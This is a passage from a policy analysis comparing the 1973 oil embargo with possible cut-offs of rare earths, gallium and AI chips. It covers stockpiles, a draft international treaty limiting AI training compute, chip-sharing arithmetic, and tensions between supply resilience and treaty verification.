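### Can stocks make up for lost processing?

Camba (2025), in *Today’s Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, argues that stockpiles cannot relieve the bottlenecks in rare earths. In 1973 the Arab producers controlled the supply of a raw material. China controls about 90 percent of rare-earth refining and nearly all magnet manufacturing, so its customers also lack the factories to refine ore and make magnets from it. Camba thinks countries must rebuild whole supply chains, and he proposes a shared reserve "measured in capacity rather than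 inventory".

The IEA agrees that stocks cannot replace new suppliers. It sees them as protection while countries build mines and refineries, and as a way to make export controls less effective. The disagreement is therefore about whether stocks can help in the meantime, and that depends on what a country stores. Camba's objection is strong against a stock of ore or oxide, but a stock of finished magnets would keep factories running even if no one outside China could make more.

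Whether the stock would last is another matter. Suppose a country loses all its imports of magnets from China, and new factories elsewhere replace them at a steady pace over three years. Half of the imports are missing on average, so the total shortage equals 18 months of normal imports:

total shortage = ½ × months until full replacement

A six-month stock covers only a third of the gap. If the country uses it to replace all the missing imports, the stock runs out in less than seven months, when more than four-fifths of the imports are still missing. Six months' supply would be enough only if the new factories could replace all the imports within a year.

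Rare-earth magnets may take longer than that. From 1 January 2027 the United States will bar Chinese rare-earth magnets from military equipment, but the Aerospace Industries Association says contractors will probably still need exemptions. MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports that few companies outside China can make the specialised magnets in large quantities. This supports Camba, because even buyers who knew the deadline could not find enough other suppliers.

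The IEA's argument is stronger for shorter disputes. A modest stock would have carried most carmakers through the Nexperia ban, and China and the United States suspended their wider trade restrictions within weeks. A country that can hold out for six months also has less reason to make concessions in the first few days. Stocks and new factories are worth more together, because the faster a country can build a factory, the smaller the stock it needs.

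China's use of export licences makes it harder to decide whether to release a stockpile. Camba notes that officials consider exports case by case and can delay approval without announcing an embargo. An importing government may not know for weeks whether its companies face slow paperwork or the start of a cut-off.

### Competition to build reserves

Governments can also cause a shortage by stockpiling. If importers buy an extra six months' supply within a year, they increase their purchases by 50 percent, compared with 10 percent a year if they spread the buying over five years. Even the slower rate could raise the price of a by-product such as gallium, because refiners cannot easily produce more.

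American defence companies fear that this will happen with Project Vault. According to MiningMX, their association urged the government to "proceed with caution" because the reserve might compete with the companies for scarce metals and make prices more volatile. The Export-Import Bank replied that the reserve would be a "shock absorber" for manufacturers, not a competitor. The reserve may protect manufacturers from shocks once it is full, but until then it has to buy in the same markets as everyone else.

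The risk is greater than it was when the United States filled its oil reserve, because the markets for many strategic minerals are far smaller than the oil market. The IEA recommends that governments coordinate their purchases and agree on when to release their stocks. Governments could also buy from new refineries outside China. That would do little to lower prices at first, but it would give the refineries a reliable customer while they expanded.

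## A supply cut-off during an AI enforcement dispute

No agreement limiting AI development is in force, so no state has withheld AI inputs to punish others for enforcing one. Predictions about how such a dispute might go can only draw on draft treaties, existing export controls and the history of oil.

### The draft agreement and its penalties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

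The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its members would limit the computing used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |

The ban would have covered some of the leading models of 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing models, but companies could do only limited further training on them.

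The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a smaller group would be too slow for most banned training. Governments would register the larger groups within 120 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly chip production to prevent a "breakout", in which a country races to build a banned system before others can stop it.

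A government accused of breaking the rules would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then call for sanctions. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either could block collective sanctions against itself. But any party with credible evidence could act alone. It would normally start with trade restrictions, asset restrictions or visa bans. As a last resort it could use cyberattacks or military force against the other country's AI hardware.

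The draft forbids reprisals against these last-resort measures if the measures are proportionate, but it does not clearly forbid retaliation against the trade sanctions that come first. Even if it did, a government that had already broken the training limits might ignore that rule too.

### Two versions of the cut-off

Suppose a member of the agreement secretly trains a model above the limit. Other members find out and restrict trade with it, and it retaliates by withholding something they need to build AI systems.

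In the first version, the penalised state, like China, refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths. China already has the legal powers to impose such a cut-off. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a separate licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China announced much broader controls that October but suspended them after trade talks with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, some restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

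In the second version, the penalised state controls chips or the tools for making them. The United States is the obvious example, although it depends on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips and on the Netherlands for lithography machines. By the end of President Biden's term, the United States had blocked sales to China of AI processors, advanced memory, lithography machines and chip-design software, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies.

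These precedents show that both governments can restrict exports, but not that either would do so in a dispute over an AI agreement, where it might also fear military action.

### Comparison with oil

The entries for minerals and chips in this table are inferences.

| | Oil in 1973 | Refined minerals | Chips and chip-making tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can importers reroute supplies? | Yes, by tanker | Partly | Rarely, but they can share computing time |
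| Does the retaliator earn more? | Yes, much more | Only if it cuts total supply | Probably not |
| When does harm appear? | Within weeks | When stocks run out | At once for new data centres, later for existing services |
| How long do large-scale substitutes take? | 2 to 10 years or more | Probably several years | Possibly a decade or more |

#### Rerouting

Oil companies could swap cargoes in 1973 because crude was nearly interchangeable and the Arab producers could not easily track tankers. Gallium of a given purity is interchangeable too, so a trader in a third country could buy it and resell it. But when each export needs a licence, officials can ask who will use the metal and refuse the licence if they suspect resale. China's suspended rules also cover goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. If China revived them, a magnet factory in a third country that supplied an embargoed customer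 would risk losing its own supply of rare earths.

AI chips would be harder to reroute than oil, partly because the agreement's register would show where every large group of chips was and where it was going. Inspectors would need that information to catch cheats, but a retaliating state could also use it to enforce an embargo.

The rules on chip-making tools would give the two leading powers even more control. The draft requires the council's consensus for any transfer of these tools between members. If the United States or China were the penalised state, it could veto the sale of a Dutch machine to a Taiwanese factory, even though it made neither the machine nor the chips. The other members could go ahead with the sale anyway, but they would be breaking the agreement they were trying to enforce. The treaty would need a rule that suspends a member's veto while it is the accused in a dispute.

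Smuggling would offer a way around the embargo, but governments that tolerated it would lose track of hardware they had promised to monitor.

Computing time is much easier to move than chips, because a data centre can serve customers in another country. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the United States were among the enforcing states, these companies could rent computing time to an ally that had stopped receiving chips. If the United States were the penalised state, it could order the companies to stop serving the enforcing countries.

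#### Revenue

The Arab producers earned more in 1973 because they cut total output and the price rose for everyone. A retaliator that only bans sales to particular countries does not gain in this way, because it sells nothing to the buyers who would now pay more. If it keeps producing as much as before, it may have to sell the surplus to its other customers at a discount.

The sanctioned state could copy the Arab producers by cutting sales to everyone. If it reduced its mineral exports by 40 percent, prices would have to rise 67 percent for it to earn the same amount. That seems achievable for gallium, since chipmakers need it and other refiners cannot quickly produce more. But the cut would also hurt countries that had taken no part in the sanctions.

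Either way, the sums are small for a large economy, as the low cost of storing gallium suggests. A mineral exporter would not grow rich from a cut-off, but it could afford to keep one going for years. Some Arab governments gave in for lack of money in 1967, but importers could not expect a mineral exporter to do the same.

Chip sales bring in far more. Anthropic, an American AI company, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Banning chip sales to several large customers could cost a state's companies tens of billions of dollars a year. Those companies would lose much less if chips were so scarce that other buyers took them, but the embargoed customers would still have a strong reason to develop alternatives.

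#### Speed of the harm

Oil importers felt the 1973 production cuts within weeks, and prices rose even sooner. A mineral cut-off would take longer to affect AI. Chipmakers would first use up their stocks of the mineral, and chips already in production would reach customers over the following months. Data centres would then receive fewer new chips but keep running their existing ones.

Other industries could suffer much sooner. Rare-earth magnets are used in cars and weapons as well as chip-making machinery. Carmakers began cutting production within weeks of China's ban on Nexperia's chips. A government that wanted quick concessions might therefore withhold minerals whose loss would close car factories, even if it did little damage to AI.

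A ban on finished chips would stop some new data centres at once. A ban on chip-making tools would at first only prevent factories from expanding, then reduce their output as machines broke down and spare parts ran out.

#### Substitutes

Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for advanced AI if governments had shut down existing chips and the industry that makes them. An alliance that still had some of the factories and engineers would need less time. But Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, notes in *The Closing Window* that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

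A country that tried to replace leading chips would also have to match a level of computing capacity that keeps rising. The record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, and the country took two years to match today's largest data centre, its data centre would have about a tenth of the record capacity by then.

Mineral refining relies on older technology, so new refineries would probably take years rather than decades to build. In either case, importers that started only after the cut-off would finish last.

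### Installed chips during a cut-off

Oil is used up when it is burned, so a country that loses 7 percent of its supply has 7 percent less to burn unless it draws on stocks. A country that loses all its deliveries of AI chips can keep using the chips it already has, just as drivers could keep using their cars if sales of new ones were banned.

The main loss from a cut-off is growth in computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That figure measures new sales, but if sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the total of all chips sold grows at the same rate. In November, Epoch AI put one year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, so 2.5-fold a year is a reasonable figure for installed chips as well.

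Suppose a country's installed computing power would have grown at that rate, and a cut-off then stops all new deliveries. If the country has no chips in storage and none of its installed chips fail or retire, then:

share of the expected level = 1 ÷ 2.5^(years of cut-off)

| Length of cut-off | Installed power (start = 100) | Expected power without the cut-off | Share of the expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
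| 3 months | 100 | 126 | 80% |
| 6 months | 100 | 158 | 63% |
| 1 year | 100 | 250 | 40% |
| 2 years | 100 | 625 | 16% |

After a year, the country still has all the computing power it started with, but only 40 percent of what it expected to have. Hospitals and companies that already use AI can therefore continue their services, but a government worried about its rivals would care more about the shortfall. If the penalised state began with the same computing power and kept growing at the usual rate, it would have two and a half times as much after a year, so the enforcing states would be falling behind the country they were trying to restrain.

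The result depends on the assumptions. If the country retired a fifth of its chips during the year, installed power would fall to 80, or 32 percent of the expected level. If instead half the usual deliveries still arrived, it would rise to 175, or 70 percent. The country would also lose less if growth slowed. Epoch AI sees some signs of slowing since 2024, although they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

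Counting raw computing power may also understate the loss, since newer chips can be better suited to current work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a country without new chips missed all that growth, it would end the year with 22 percent of the capacity it would have had by keeping pace.

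#### Remote shutdown

Installed chips would keep running only if nobody else could switch them off. The draft agreement lists remote deactivation among the tools the council might use when it cannot verify what a group of chips is doing. Scher and colleagues also mention two stronger options they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches to shut down each other's data centres permanently, or new chips could be designed to stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.

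Either option would help enforce the agreement, but it would also create a new chokepoint. A penalised state with a share in the licensing could refuse to renew its opponents' licences and stop their chips as each licence expired. AI users would then be at least as exposed as oil users were in 1973. To prevent this, the agreement could let the other licensors keep chips running when one of them is under penalty.

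### The four oil responses applied to AI

#### Sharing

The IEA's sharing formula spreads a loss of oil across all member countries, and a similar rule could do the same for a loss of computing power. Suppose countries A, B and C belong to a group whose computing power normally grows 2.5-fold a year, and a retaliating state stops chip deliveries to B alone.

| Units of computing power | A | B | C | Group |
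|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected after a year | 150 | 75 | 25 | 250 |
| Available after the cut-off | 150 | 30 | 25 | 205 |
| Available after sharing | 123 | 61.5 | 20.5 | 205 |
| Given up (−) or received (+) | −27 | +31.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

Sharing would reduce B's shortfall from 60 percent of what it expected to 18 percent, and every other member would also have 18 percent less than it expected. B could receive its share over the network, so nobody would have to ship chips or ask the treaty's inspectors to approve a transfer.

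Governments would have to overcome the same reluctance to share that Britain and France showed in 1973. Companies own most of the computing power and may have promised it to customers. B might also refuse to run military or intelligence work on another country's machines. Sharing would help very little if the retaliator cut off the whole group, since every member would be short.

#### Stocks

Emergency stocks suit minerals better than chips, because most metals keep well and chips lose value quickly. Growth in computing power also increases the reserve a country needs. If a country's installed computing power would have grown from 100 to 250 units in a year, it would need 150 units to replace the missing deliveries, or one and a half times what it already had. At that growth rate, even a three-month reserve would have to equal about a quarter of its installed chips.

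In the first version of the scenario, mineral stocks would give chipmakers time to find other suppliers. In the second, stocks of spare parts could keep existing factories working, but they would not help a country that has no advanced chip factory and relies on the retaliator for finished chips.

#### Using less

Governments could ration computing time as they rationed petrol, giving hospitals and power grids priority over advertising or entertainment. They could redirect computing power faster than a country can replace its cars, because operators can move a chip from one job to another almost immediately.

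Companies also learn to do more with the same chips. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to between a third and a sixtieth of the previous year's amount. But the draft agreement restricts research into more efficient training, since it would let people build dangerous models with fewer chips. It also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips. The most effective ways to save computing power would therefore need permission or be illegal. Finding more efficient ways to run existing models might still be allowed.

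The limits on training would free some chips. If a country had used half its AI chips for training that the agreement now bans, switching them to running existing models would double its capacity to run models, which equals about nine months of growth at the recent rate. The true share is uncertain, and some companies would still use chips for permitted training.

A cap on chip production would reduce the harm further. Scher and colleagues want any cap to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion. If the cap let computing power grow by 20 percent a year, a country that received no chips for a year would still have 83 percent of the computing power it expected, compared with 40 percent if growth were 2.5-fold a year.

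An agreement that worked would thus make its members less vulnerable to a chip embargo. But the retaliator might be counting on members to lose confidence in enforcement and start training larger models again. They would then suddenly want all the chips they could get, and would lose that protection.

#### Finding other suppliers

New mineral refineries would reduce dependence on China without making AI harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues propose that monitoring start with memory and processor factories, later production stages such as packaging, and key inputs such as lithography machines. Inspectors would not need to search an extra gallium refinery for hidden chips.

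Importers would have trouble building new chip factories under the draft agreement, because it restricts research on better ways to make AI chips as well as the transfer of tools. A country that tried to develop its own version of a withheld machine might need the treaty organisation's permission.

### Resilience and verification

Stockpiles and more factories would protect importers best in a long chip embargo, but Barnett warns that both could make an agreement impossible to verify.

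#### National chip stockpiles

Barnett expects that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect, to keep some AI capacity outside the agreement's controls. A government that stockpiled only to protect itself against an embargo might look the same to its rivals, who would see a large purchase of chips that never appeared in a known data centre. Even an honest government has to prove that it has no hidden stock elsewhere, and Barnett thinks this would be especially hard at military sites.

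Declared stocks could solve part of the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes physical inspections that governments could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. The same method should work even better in a warehouse. Chips in sealed crates without power cannot train anything, so inspectors would not have to check for banned training, which is technically difficult in a data centre.

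Declaring a stock would not stop its owner from using it. Suppose a country has a million installed chips and stores enough for three months of normal growth, about 260,000. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. The country could expel the inspectors, install the stored chips and have more than enough for a banned model. Even a one-month reserve would hold almost 80,000. Inspectors would notice quickly, and the country would need buildings and electricity for the chips, so other governments would have some time to respond. But the production cap in the draft is meant to prevent this kind of surplus.

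The reserve might also be unavailable when its owner needed it. Under the draft, the treaty organisation must approve transfers of chips, and each council member can veto the organisation's decisions. A penalised council member could therefore try to block the release of its opponents' emergency stocks. The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons without prior approval, but governments might disagree about whether an embargo qualifies.

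Automatic release would avoid that dispute. Members could agree in advance that a country may draw a fixed number of chips each month once its deliveries fall by a set amount, much as a 7 percent loss triggers oil sharing. They could also store the stock in a third country, so that its owner could not seize it during a breakout. Members would have to trust whoever decided that the trigger had been reached and whoever guarded the warehouse.

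Stocks of minerals and spare parts involve much less conflict. Gallium can't be used to train a model until a factory has made it into chips, and inspectors would be watching the factories.

#### More chip factories

Barnett calls the chip industry's concentration an asset and wants governments to preserve it. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so inspectors can follow new chips from a few starting points. If many countries had such factories, inspectors would have to watch more places and persuade more governments.

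The same concentration endangers importers, because one government with influence over the right factory or machine could stop supplies to everyone else. A second source would weaken that threat only if it did not depend on the same machines, materials and software. Two American companies that both have their chips made in Taiwan, for example, are not independent sources.

The extra monitoring may be manageable. Scher and colleagues point out that international inspectors already watch more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, whereas perhaps two or three plants can make the type of processor used in most AI chips. Even if three plants became six, there would be few sites to inspect. Barnett's minimum condition is that governments let chip-making tools go only to countries likely to accept monitoring. This would allow some new factories in allied states.

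The more serious risk is that the host country later leaves the agreement and keeps its factory. Scher and colleagues therefore propose stricter rules for chipmaking tools than for chips. They reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many. The draft agreement requires a departing member to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chips and chipmaking tools, but a government determined to build banned AI might refuse.

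A modest amount of spare factory capacity in a few monitored countries would probably be worth the added risk. If every major power built its own complete chip industry, a supply embargo would do almost no harm, but threatening to deny chips to a country that broke the agreement would also have almost no effect.

### Is oil the right comparison?

In *Digital oil* (*International Affairs*, 2025), Russell and McGravey argue that oil is a better analogy for chips and AI than nuclear technology. They write that in both industries private companies dominate, countries compete for access and supply chains are vulnerable. They recommend international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips, along with domestic policies to keep the market stable.

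In 1973, oil companies decided who went short of oil because governments had not agreed on a formula for sharing it. Five companies now own most of the world's AI computing power, and governments have no formula for sharing that either. If an embargo began now, these companies would probably have to choose which customers and countries to serve first.

Oil is also one of the few strategic goods for which governments have built a large international system of emergency stocks and tested it in real crises. Nuclear treaties are a much better guide to catching violators than to keeping factories supplied.

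The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a similar system would suit advanced AI because training it takes huge, visible facilities and scarce equipment. Each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods with civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

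Those numbers weaken the oil analogy. In 1973 the embargoed countries could buy from Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela, but a buyer that loses the only supplier of a lithography machine has no alternative. An importer that relied on the oil record alone would therefore expect too much from rerouting. It would also overestimate the damage from the first months of a chip embargo, because installed chips keep running.

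The oil embargo is a better guide than nuclear agreements to what importers can do when a supplier stops selling, and it fits minerals more closely than chips. Nuclear agreements are more useful for working out how to find hidden chips and decide who may own them.

The enforcing states might also be the ones withholding chips. Under Belfield's proposal, countries without approved AI regulation would lose the right to import the most advanced chips. The installed-chip calculation applies here too, because a violator that had already bought enough chips to train its banned model could keep training after sanctions began. Enforcers would therefore need to stop deliveries early or find a way to reach the chips already running.
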